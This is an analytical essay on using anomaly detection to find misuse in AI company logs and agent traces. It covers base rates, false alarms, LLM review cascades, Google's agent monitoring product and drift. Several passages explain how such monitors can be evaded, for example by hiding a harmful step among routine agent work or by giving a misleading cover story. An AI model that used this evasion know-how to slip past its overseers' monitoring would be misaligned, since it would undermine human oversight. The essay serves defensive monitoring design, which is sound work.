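Anomaly detection assumes that misuse produces unusual behaviour and that defenders can distinguish it from harmless unusual behaviour. If either assumption fails, the detector misses misuse or raises alarms that nobody can use. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, the source of the first assumption, left open whether most intrusions cause anomalies and whether a defender can tell those anomalies from others. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) criticised researchers for building detectors for the next 19 years without addressing either question.

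Four invented cases from an AI company's logs help to test the premises.

| Case | What happens | Unusual? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | A clerk asks for a list of unpaid invoices | no | no |
| Pigment | A museum chemist has an agent model how an arsenic-based green paint breaks down and look up how toxic the products are | yes | no |
| Estates | A customer has an agent match death notices with property records and write to lawyers in the name of invented heirs | yes | yes |
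| Customer list | A sales manager who is about to leave has an agent export the firm's customers to a spreadsheet, as the sales team does every week, and plans to take it to a competitor | no | yes |

A detector that measured unusualness perfectly would flag both the pigment project and the estate letters, but the pigment project would be a false alarm. The detector would also miss the customer list. A better sequence model would not fix these errors, because it would only measure unusualness more accurately.

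### Misuse that looks normal

The first premise dates from a time when defenders watched single computers with a known set of users. Gates and Taylor argue that it does not hold on networks, where attacks are often not rare. They cite traffic logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for one arbitrarily chosen day, on which 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. These scans produced about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A model trained on this traffic would treat scanning as normal.

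AI logs could have the same problem, since new misuse is not always rare. If thousands of customers already do something harmful that the company has not noticed, the baseline contains it, and the detector will classify the next case as normal.

Iglesias and others, cited by Rimmer and colleagues, measured how far attacks lie from the rest of the traffic. Attacks had a higher average distance, but their distances overlapped strongly with those of other traffic. Attackers can also increase this overlap on purpose. Tan and others, whose work Gates and Taylor describe, located a detector's blind spots and then changed attacks to fall inside them.

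An attack can also be new in only one respect. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed or repaired, and researchers often cite such attacks as the reason for using anomaly detection. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 20 years of them, using 42 incidents they had collected and two public databases with 380 and 892 records. They concluded that attackers exploited new flaws through familiar behaviour. The newness of the flaws partly reflects the choice of sources, since both databases list only attacks on undisclosed flaws.

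The distinction is still useful for AI logs. A new trick for getting around a model's restrictions is like a new flaw, but the person using it may want the same phishing emails that earlier users wanted. A classifier that recognises phishing emails could catch this person from the model's output, without an anomaly detector.

The customer list example completely violates the first premise, because the manager's request, tool calls and output match those of colleagues who export the list for good reasons. Distillation campaigns, which collect a model's answers to train a rival model, can also consist of ordinary questions.

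### Differences that the log leaves out

Whether the second premise holds depends on what data the defender stores. Rimmer and colleagues report that Zeek, an open-source network monitor that can read the content of web requests, detects cross-site scripting effectively because the injected script puts unusual characters into the request. The flow records that Clausen and colleagues used to build their detector did not contain those characters, and the detector missed all 41 cross-site scripting sessions.

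Anomaly detection should therefore work better on AI logs that include text than on flow records. If a log holds only the names of tools, the estates case appears as a series of web searches, database lookups and outgoing letters, which a sales team's agent might also produce. If the log includes the text, it shows the customer claiming to be related to one dead stranger after another, which few other customers do.

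Whether behaviour looks unusual also depends on how requests are grouped. One letter to a lawyer about an inheritance is ordinary, but forty from one account, each for a different heir, are very unusual. A detector that scored every request separately would miss this pattern even if it could read the full text.

As with the tokens for flow records, someone has to guess which features will expose misuse. Radford, Richardson and Davis concede that "unsupervised" is therefore something of a misnomer for their models. A request can be unusual in topic, language, length or tone, and most of these differences have nothing to do with harm. The pigment project might get a high score only because few customers mention arsenic.

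### Finding outliers without examples

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known case against the third premise in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to explain why machine learning had succeeded commercially in product recommendation and text recognition, but hardly anybody used it to detect intrusions on working networks. They start with the difference between finding similar things and finding outliers. Amazon can recommend products because it looks for items that customers tend to buy together. If it looked for items they don't buy together, the answer would be far less clear, since many pairs of products have no buyers in common.

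Someone looking for new attacks has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect. The model of normal traffic must be nearly perfect, because any harmless activity it fails to cover becomes a false alarm. Sommer and Paxson thought this unrealistic because, even within one network, basic properties such as bandwidth, connection duration and the mix of applications vary enormously over seconds or hours. Totals over days or weeks are steadier, but a small attack can go unnoticed in them.

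They concluded that machine learning is better at finding variants of known attacks than new ones. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) quotes their description of machine learning's strength as "finding activity that is similar to something previously seen".

Normal use of a general-purpose AI system is probably even more diverse than network traffic, because people use it for whatever they are working on. A pigment project would be routine in a conservation laboratory, but an anomaly detector trained on all customers' activity may have had nothing similar in its training data. Comparing an account's activity with its own history would help after the project had run for a few weeks, but not on the first day.

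*Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* replies directly to Sommer and Paxson that methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data have improved since 2010, and that manufacturers now use machine learning to find defects on car assembly lines, where mistakes are also expensive. The comparison with manufacturing is not very convincing, because a manufacturer can specify the shape of a car part but nobody can specify what a customer will normally ask an AI system.

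In experiments, sequence models trained without labels ranked two very rare attacks, Heartbleed and infiltration, well above most other traffic, but did no better than chance on several web attacks. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, applied 47 algorithms to 11 datasets and simulated the arrival of previously unseen attacks. Unsupervised meta-learning, which combines several simpler detectors, detected these attacks better than the other approaches.

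A detector can find some attacks without being trained on any. Radford, Richardson and Davis caution that their data can only show whether a method finds the particular types of attack it contains. They expect a defender who has thought about likely attackers to do better than fully unsupervised learning.

Examples of old attacks may also help to find new ones. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a detector on both known attacks and harmless traffic. The detector significantly outperformed pure anomaly detectors on attack classes absent from its training data. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to learn from attacks where possible, though they would have predicted less success on classes that were new to the detector.

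The similarity between new attacks and the training attacks may explain the result. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* cites an experiment by Sarhan and others in which detectors found most of the attack classes withheld from training but failed on some whose features differed markedly from those of the training attacks. The paper's own results are consistent with this explanation.

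An AI company would probably find the same division. A classifier trained on other kinds of inheritance fraud may well recognise the invented heirs. The company needs an anomaly detector for misuse unlike any it has on record, and there Sommer and Paxson's objections apply in full.

### Harmless oddities

Much of what looks strange on a network is harmless. Gates and Taylor collected examples going back to 1990, when researchers traced the anomalies on one computer science department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning device, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. In 2005, Lakhina and others identified eight classes of anomaly in network traffic, only four of which were potentially malicious. In 2022, Rimmer and colleagues wrote that a network anomaly is most probably a false alert.

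Test data can hide the problem if it lacks harmless anomalies, because a detector then has little opportunity to raise a false alarm. Gates and Taylor list this lack among the known faults of a dataset that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated in 1998 and many researchers have used. In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) try to reduce false alarms by training a second, supervised model on the detections of an unsupervised one. They report F1 scores above 98%, but one of their two datasets, NSL-KDD, is derived from the 1998 simulation, and the other is CICIDS2017, whose errors the previous section described.

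Sommer and Paxson stress that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other fields. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. In intrusion detection, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, so a defender cannot freely accept more of one to reduce the other. At an AI company, a false alarm could also cause the chemist to lose an account.

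Command lines, the typed instructions that operate a computer, are readable text, so they are closer to an agent's tool calls than flow records are. They too produce many harmless outliers. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a detector for Windows command lines that caught 81.8% of malicious commands while falsely flagging one in 1,000 harmless ones. The system has a separate anomaly score, with a threshold that flags about 5% of harmless commands. In a large company that would mean thousands of alerts a day, so the paper recommends the score only as an optional aid for analysts.

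In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron put such outliers to a different use, looking for them in command lines that the security company Sophos collected during January 2025. One version of their system processed about 50 million unique command lines a day using expert-designed features, such as how random the text was and whether it resembled known ways of stealing passwords. Another version, which needed less computing, sampled 4 million a day and used a pretrained model to turn each into a vector. The researchers then picked out the outliers with three standard methods, including the isolation forest. Many outliers differed only in a parameter or a variable name, so the researchers removed near-duplicates before using OpenAI's o3-mini to label the rest as harmless or malicious.

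The outliers were valuable as a remarkably varied collection of harmless commands, which Gelman and Bergeron had not expected. They now describe using anomaly detection directly to find malicious commands as ineffective. They do not report how many outliers were malicious, so readers cannot tell from their figures how badly this direct approach would have performed.

They added the harmless outliers to the training data of a supervised classifier. Such classifiers usually learn what is harmless from simple, frequent commands and then mistake complicated, rare ones for attacks. The table gives the AUC on an expert-labelled test set drawn partly from investigations of real incidents.

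| Source of the original labels | Original training data | With outliers from 50 million a day | With outliers from 4 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.708 |
| Rules, sandbox tests, customer cases and telemetry | 0.614 | 0.894 | 0.806 |

The improvement varied widely. It reached 28 points for the classifier with the richer set of labels, but the version that used fewer resources barely helped the rule-based classifier. On a second test, with data from the three weeks after training, every classifier already had an AUC above 0.997, leaving almost no room for improvement.

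An AI company could use the pigment project in the same way, as a labelled example to teach a misuse classifier that a request about arsenic need not involve poisoning. This would reduce false alarms about known kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't find new kinds. It could even hide them, because if the labelling model mislabelled the estate letters as the work of an honest genealogist, the classifier would learn that such letters are harmless.

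Sophos's analysts checked a full week of anomalies and found that nearly 100% of the "harmless" labels were right. But if almost all the outliers were harmless anyway, a model that labelled them all harmless would also have done well. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a system for defending applications built on language models, sets the demanding requirement that the error rate of such labels not exceed the defender's target false positive rate.

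### What an alarm means

Suppose a network detector reports that a computer has sent four times its usual amount of data to an unfamiliar address. The cause could be a new backup service or data theft. Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between such a report and what it means for the defender.

Whether unusual behaviour is harmful depends partly on local rules, which an analyst needs to know. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing software, which a military site might forbid and a university might consider normal. An alarm about the same traffic would then be correct at the military site but false at the university. They also doubt that overworked administrators have time to investigate unexplained anomalies on top of the many known threats they already face. *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* says that adoption of machine learning in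 working intrusion detection systems is still poor, and that hard-to-explain models are an obstacle to trust.

AI logs that contain text make it much easier to tell whether unusual behaviour is harmful. An analyst could recognise the fraud in a few minutes by reading the estate letters and the searches that preceded them, but could not recognise it from byte counts. A language model could also read each flagged trace first and explain it to the analyst.

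In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models investigate attacks using a computer's audit logs, which list low-level operations such as reading a file or opening a connection. They gave five frontier models tasks from 51 scenarios, which included both attacks and ordinary work such as installing software or browsing the web. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations usually covered the main steps without adding false details. Several models were good at recognising stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Larger models were not always better than smaller ones.

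The models' explanations suggest that unusual names and large amounts of activity made them suspicious. Both also raise anomaly scores, so a language model used to check an anomaly detector's alarms might make the same mistakes as the detector. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed. Agent traces may be easier to judge than audit logs because they usually begin with a request that states a purpose, but Anand and colleagues did not test agent traces.

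Their results are compatible with Sophos's near-perfect labels, because a reviewer who clears only obviously safe cases will rarely be wrong when clearing one but may still accuse many innocent people.

Some of what a defender needs to know is not in the text. The sales manager has no reason to tell the agent about the new job, so even a careful reader would find only a routine export. The chemist may mention working for a museum, but a poisoner could claim the same. Text has a disadvantage here compared with byte counts, because the suspect writes much of it and can include a cover story that misleads both human reviewers and language models.

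Authorisation is just as hard to establish. An agent that probes a company's server for weaknesses may be doing security work the owner commissioned or starting a break-in, and the two traces could be identical. A recorded approval shows that the user allowed a step, but not that the user had the right to allow it. The AI company would have to look outside the log, for example at a contract or a register of verified security researchers, or ask the server's owner.

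### Narrowing the search

Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to start from a specific threat and keep the detector's scope narrow, rather than choose a learning method first and then look for a problem to solve with it. They do not advise giving up on anomaly detection. Gates and Taylor similarly recommend deciding which malicious activities matter and which of their features might look unusual. According to Rimmer and colleagues, researchers have increasingly taken this approach, with separate detectors for botnets, floods and data theft.

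For example, an AI company could look only for stored data leaving a customer's organisation by an unusual route. The detector would learn where the organisation's agents normally send files and messages, and raise an alarm at a new destination. It would not flag the pigment project, but it could flag the clerk's agent forwarding a whole mailbox to a stranger, however the attacker had worded the hidden instruction. The analyst would know at once why that alarm mattered.

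The estate letters would not trigger it either, because they involve a different kind of harm. A narrow detector can find new ways of causing a harm that the defender already worries about, but somebody has to think of the harm first. For harms that nobody has thought of, a company can still use the anomaly score to choose which traces people should read, without assuming that a high score means misuse.

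The system in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* does something similar, choosing samples for human review based on their risk, novelty and possible effect on customers. It draws these samples from cases its detectors flagged or nearly flagged, so a company looking for entirely new misuse would also have to sample the remaining traffic. Reviewers would then have some chance of finding the estate letters. The customer list would still be very hard to find because nothing in its trace is novel.

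## False alarms when misuse is rare

Checking false alarms takes time, so a company can only use an anomaly detector if its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is reasonably high. In the first section's example of 1,000 sessions, 2% of the sessions were misuse and 23% of the alarms were real. Misuse of a real AI system is probably much rarer than 2%, and the same detector's precision would then be far lower.

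### From error rates to precision

Bayes' theorem gives the precision of a detector from its error rates and the base rate. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Misuse that raises an alarm then makes up b × d of all units, and harmless units that raise one make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the real alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

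For the 1,000 sessions, this gives 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.049), or 23%. When b is small, 1 − b is almost 1, so real alarms outnumber false ones only if f is smaller than b × d. If one unit in 100,000 is misuse, a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms for each real one, even if it catches all the misuse.

Most people guess wrong on problems like this because they ignore the base rate. Axelsson illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

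Axelsson then worked through the example of a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million audit records (log entries about what happened on its machines) a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
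| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Counting events confirms the results. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 adds one false alarm a day to the two real alarms. A rate of 1 in 1,000 adds about 100.

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only eight points, whereas a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes the detector worthless. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and compared the required rate with the test results available in 2000. Several systems had false positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. CBAM's rate of 0.16% is low for a network anomaly detector but would still be 160 times too high. This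 comparison is only approximate, because CBAM's unit is a session of flows and Axelsson's is ten audit records.

One sequence model, a hidden Markov model built by Warrender and others, nearly met Axelsson's target. It modelled the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by nine privileged programs. Axelsson cautioned that this result was hard to generalise. A program that does one job all day is much more regular than a network, so the result may apply more to an AI agent with a single narrow task than to a general-purpose assistant.

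### Ten million sessions a day

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem.

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 840 hours of work a day, or 105 people on eight-hour shifts. Accuracy, the share of all sessions judged correctly, would not reveal this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

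The 100 cases also include misuse the company already knows how to find. If its classifiers catch 95 of them, the anomaly detector can find at most five more, while still raising 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 2,000 would then identify misuse that the classifiers missed.

Nobody knows the base rate of an undiscovered kind of misuse. The company can still measure precision by checking a random sample of its alarms, but the detection rate is much harder to measure. In the example, the ten missed sessions are among almost 10 million that raised no alarm, so a reviewer would have to read roughly a million of those to find one of the ten.

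### How analysts handle alarms

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false alarms at 99% and added, "but we still have to look at them." Other estimates were lower, and one participant reported 50 real threats in every 200 alerts.

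According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the 99% consisted mostly of what analysts called benign triggers, in which the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, one tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that knew they had them and had decided to keep them. The analysts distinguished these from errors by the tool, such as an alarm about SQL injection every time a furniture seller sold a "drop table". The prevalence of benign triggers may partly explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and others found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem.

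The museum chemist's pigment project would trigger an anomaly detector even though it is benign. An analyst would still have to check it, and it counts as a false alarm in every calculation here.

The study is weaker evidence about anomaly detection than its title suggests, since only two of the surveyed practitioners reported using tools based on machine learning. Most of the complaints are about rules, which come with a description of what they detect, whereas an anomaly score gives an analyst less information for judging an alarm.

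Too many false alarms can also make people ignore real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Many centres do the same because they don't trust the alarms enough to let software interrupt the business.

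Analysts who do check an alarm can reach the right decision without understanding it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases based on real alarms from their own systems, and asked them to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the cases well.

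The figures come from only six cases at one centre, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that they hold elsewhere. But the gap would matter to an AI company, which may have to tell a customer why it closed an account. It would also make the detector harder to improve, because an engineer can't fix a recurring false alarm without knowing what caused it.

### Longer traces raise more false alarms

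A detector that scores each trace by its most surprising event, as Radford and colleagues did with groups of flows, gives long traces more chances to raise an alarm. Suppose one harmless event in 1,000 exceeds the threshold. If events are independent, the probability that a harmless trace of n events contains at least one such event is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Events in the trace | Harmless traces flagged |
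|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

The 0.1% false positive rate in the example of 10 million sessions was per session. If it had been per event, and each session had 200 events, the company would get 1.8 million false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

Events in a real trace are not independent. Dependence can't raise the share of harmless traces flagged by much, because that share can never exceed 200 × 0.001, or 20%, but it can lower it considerably. An agent that has looked up one arsenic compound will probably look up more, so surprising events tend to cluster. If they always came in runs of ten, only about 2% of harmless traces would contain any.

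The simplest remedy is to set the threshold on whole traces. The company records the highest surprisal in each of many presumably harmless traces and picks the value that 99.9% of these maximums stay below. Clausen and colleagues set CBAM's threshold for sessions this way. The method doesn't need to assume that events are independent, because the recorded traces already include any runs of surprising events.

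A single threshold for all traces still produces most of its false alarms on long traces. The company can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for different lengths or by correcting each score for length. For the correction, let q be the share of harmless events at least as surprising as the trace's most surprising event. If events are independent, the probability that a harmless trace of n events contains an event at least that surprising is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 0.1% for a trace of ten events and 2% for a trace of 200, so the same maximum is more unusual in the shorter trace.

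This correction makes misuse harder to detect in long traces. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1% for traces of 200 events, the detector can raise an alarm on only about one in 200,000 harmless events. An attacker could therefore hide a harmful step by having the agent do a lot of routine work around it. Cutting traces into pieces of 20 events doesn't solve the problem, because a trace of 200 events then has ten chances to raise a false alarm.

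The unit-of-analysis problem, as Axelsson called it, is deciding how much data a detector should examine before one can say that it has missed an attack. Axelsson used ten records throughout, but thought that a more detailed study would define different units for different attacks and detectors. For example, an intruder with a stolen password may leave traces in many more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence.

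Instead of using a fixed threshold, a company could also have people read the 200 highest-scoring traces each day. That keeps the workload constant, but it doesn't increase the number of those traces that are actual misuse.

### Reviewing alarms in stages

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how junior analysts on security teams sort incoming alerts and pass the more complex or serious cases to experienced colleagues. An AI company can divide the work similarly by giving every session an anomaly score that takes little compute, having a language model read the sessions with high scores, and leaving the final decision to a person.

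In the example of 10 million sessions, the anomaly score produced 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose the language model keeps 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so the precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. Two people could check them all in a day, at five minutes per alarm. However, the language model would miss nine cases of misuse, in addition to the ten that the anomaly score missed.

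The calculation assumes that the language model confirms only 1% of the false alarms it receives, which are the strangest harmless sessions of the day. A test on ordinary sessions could be very misleading. A model that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless sessions would flag about 100,000 of them, and these could include all 10,000 that the anomaly detector wrongly flagged. The model would then remove no false alarms. If it confirmed 30% of the false alarms, people would receive 3,000 of them along with the 81 real alarms, and precision would fall to 2.6%.

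The language model and the anomaly detector are likely to share some false alarms, since the unusual names and heavy activity that made language models suspicious in Anand and colleagues' tests can also raise an anomaly score. A language model might also flag the pigment project, because arsenic is a poison. The company should therefore test the language model on a sample of the detector's false alarms. It could also give the model information that the detector lacks, such as the account's history or contract.

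The cascade can also miss cases, because the language model never sees a session that the initial score did not flag. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) provides some evidence of how many cases can be missed this way. It compares three small language models with two conventional tools on 75 scenarios of people and programs logging in to a computer. The best language model, Llama 3.1 8B, detected 88.2% of the anomalous scenarios. OpenSearch, which learns from past activity and flags statistical departures from it, detected only 25.5%. If the language model had read only the scenarios that OpenSearch flagged, the two together could have detected at most 25.5% of the anomalous ones.

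Henshaw and Karmakar's results also show how good a detector can look when misuse is common. Their published percentages imply that the test had 51 anomalous and 24 normal scenarios, and that Llama flagged 45 of the anomalous ones and two of the normal ones. So 45 of its 47 alarms were correct, a precision of 96%. But two errors in 24 is a false positive rate of about 8%, which would mean more than 800,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. Henshaw and Karmakar propose using language models to supplement existing tools, not to replace them. If Llama reviewed the 10,090 alarms from the example with the same error rates, it would pass on about 79 real and 830 false ones.

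The 8% is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 normal scenarios. A common rule of thumb is that if a test on n harmless cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Even if there were no false alarms in 24 cases, the true rate could still be 12%. To show that a detector meets Axelsson's requirement of one in 100,000, a company would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

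A company can check for missed cases by giving the language model a random sample of sessions with low scores. People could hardly read a million sessions to find one case of misuse, but the model could, if the company is willing to pay. The main difficulty would then be the model's own false alarms in such a large sample.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells a cascade of this kind to businesses that run their own AI agents on its cloud. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that Agent Anomaly Detection was available as a private preview, which customers have to apply to join. It works alongside a separate product that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, looks for activity such as connections to known malicious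 addresses. Google has therefore combined anomaly detection with something close to signatures, as the designers of NIDES did.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical and small machine-learning models first scan the logs for outliers. A language model then examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language. The third layer looks more closely at individual tool calls and their inputs. The findings go to a dashboard where the customer's security staff can follow them up. Customers must record the full text of prompts and responses, so the product would not work on the sparser logs described in the first section.

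Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that can list a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The user could be a new warehouse manager or somebody copying the catalogue for a competitor. The language model has to judge from the text of the session which is more likely.

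Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rate, false positive rate or precision. It also leaves out the share of sessions the first layer passes on and how often the language model overrules that layer. Without these figures, a customer can't do the calculation above for its own agents.

Some results are available for one part of the product, a detector for sessions that waste tokens, the pieces of text by which AI providers charge. In December, *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported tests of the detector on simulated reviews of legal documents. Google caught 76% of deliberately wasteful sessions with the detector, up from 29% without it, and had no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work.

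Legitimate work that is demanding makes a good test, since a lawyer with a large pile of contracts also uses many tokens. But Pogorelec reports "no additional false alarms" without giving the number the other detectors had already raised or the number of simulated sessions. If 300 of the sessions were legitimate, the rule of thumb would allow a false positive rate of up to 1%. Wasting tokens is also a known kind of misuse with recognisable patterns, so a customer can learn little from the 76% about how well the product finds new kinds.

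Google plans to let customers describe their own anomalies in ordinary language and test the resulting detectors on past traffic. Before switching a detector on, a customer could count the alarms it would have raised last month and check a sample of them. This would give a fair estimate of the detector's precision on that customer's agents. It would not show how much misuse the detector had missed, unless somebody knew which past sessions were misuse.

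### The cost to wrongly flagged users

Whether a precision of 45% is good enough depends on what the company does after an alarm. If an analyst only reads the trace, a false alarm mainly takes up the analyst's time and intrudes somewhat on the customer's privacy. If the company suspends accounts automatically, 100 innocent customers a day lose access in the example. Without the language model's review, 10,000 innocent customers a day would lose access.

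Suppose suspending a misuser prevents a harm H, and suspending an innocent customer causes a harm C. Suspending everyone flagged does more good than harm if 81 × H is greater than 100 × C, so H has to be more than about 1.2 times C. If the company acted on the anomaly score alone, H would have to be more than about 111 times C. Preventing help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people might justify that, but preventing wasted tokens would not. A company could reasonably use different thresholds for different responses, but an anomaly score doesn't show which kind of harm is involved, so somebody has to read the trace first.

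Google's product runs about two minutes behind the conversation and lets the agent continue. A false alarm therefore doesn't affect the user until somebody acts on it, but the agent may finish a harmful step before anyone is alerted. To stop such steps in time, a company has to let software interrupt them, and then every false alarm directly disrupts a user's work.

A false alarm can also harm people whose own sessions raised no alarm. Many customers reach an AI model through another firm's application, and the AI company may see them all as one account. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced in November that such firms can attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests. Google can then attribute a violation to one person, which helps it avoid taking action against the firm's whole project. The identifier limits how many people a wrong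 decision affects, but it doesn't help the person wrongly accused.

False alarms also accumulate for anyone who uses the system often. Somebody with ten sessions a day has 3,650 a year. If each session had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, that person would have a 97% chance of at least one. The chance would be under 4% at the rate after the language model's review, which is one in 100,000.

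These averages assume that false alarms fall on everybody equally, but an anomaly detector flags people whose work is unusual. The chemist might be flagged every week, and so might a customer who writes in a language few others use. The company could record that an analyst has cleared the chemist's project and raise the threshold for similar requests from that account. But a thief who stole the chemist's password would also benefit from the higher threshold.

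## When normal activity changes

Drift is a change over time in the activity a detector monitors, which makes its baseline or threshold out of date. For example, a company that measures its detector's false positive rate in March cannot rely on that figure in June. By then, customers may have found new uses for the AI system, or the company may have replaced the system, but the detector still compares new activity with activity from March.

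### Four kinds of drift

| What changes | Example | Effect on an anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of harmless activity | Many accountants sign up before a tax deadline | More false alarms, or fewer |
| What counts as misuse | The company forbids a use it used to allow | None, although the right answer has changed |
| The logging | A software update renames a tool | Every call to the tool looks new |
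| The misuse | Fraudsters switch from letters to phone scripts | Depends on whether the new method is also unusual |

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, describe drift with the formula P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), where x is an event and y is its label, harmless or not. The accountants change P(x), which is how often each kind of event occurs. The new rule changes P(y | x), the chance that a given event is misuse. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that a change in P(y | x) can leave the observed data unchanged, which makes it harder to notice. When a company forbids some use, its log looks the same the day after as it did the day before. The detector will keep treating that use as normal because it is common in the baseline, so the company needs a rule or a classifier to find it.

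If a detector's threshold is fixed, a new mix of customers can change the number of false alarms even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose programmers account for 5% of harmless sessions, and the detector flags 1% of theirs but only 0.05% of everybody else's. The overall false positive rate is then about 0.1%. If programmers grow to 20% of sessions, it rises to 0.24%. Han and colleagues say that a change in P(x) alone does not harm a detector, which may hold for an ideal detector but not always for one with a fixed threshold.

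Changes in logging are a nuisance in all software. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) list software updates, configuration changes and differences between installations as reasons why logs keep changing. If an update renames a mail search tool, the new name is a token that wasn't in the sequence model's training data, so the model gives every call to the tool a high surprisal. An engineer can fix this in minutes by mapping the new name to the old one, once someone realises the new name is the cause.

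A detector trained without examples of attacks should still work when misuse changes, as long as the new misuse differs from the baseline of normal activity. Han and colleagues note that such a detector depends more on normal activity staying the same.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless sessions follow a normal distribution, and the company sets its threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 2.59 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 0.5% of harmless sessions exceed it.

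| Change in harmless scores | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Up by a quarter of a standard deviation | 0.23% |
| Up by half | 0.48% |
| Up by one | 1.83% |
| Same mean, 20% more spread | 0.50% |
| Down by half | 0.02% |

In the earlier example of 10 million sessions a day, a shift in scores of half a standard deviation would increase false alarms from 10,000 to about 48,000. The shift might be hard to notice on a chart of the average score, because nearly all the harmless sessions would still score within their old range. Fewer alarms, as in the last row, may mean that the detector has improved or that all scores have fallen, including those of misuse.

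The fivefold increase assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which thins out quickly at the extremes, so a small shift moves many more sessions over the threshold. If the scores followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the same shift would raise the rate only to about 0.16%. A company should therefore measure the effect on its own scores.

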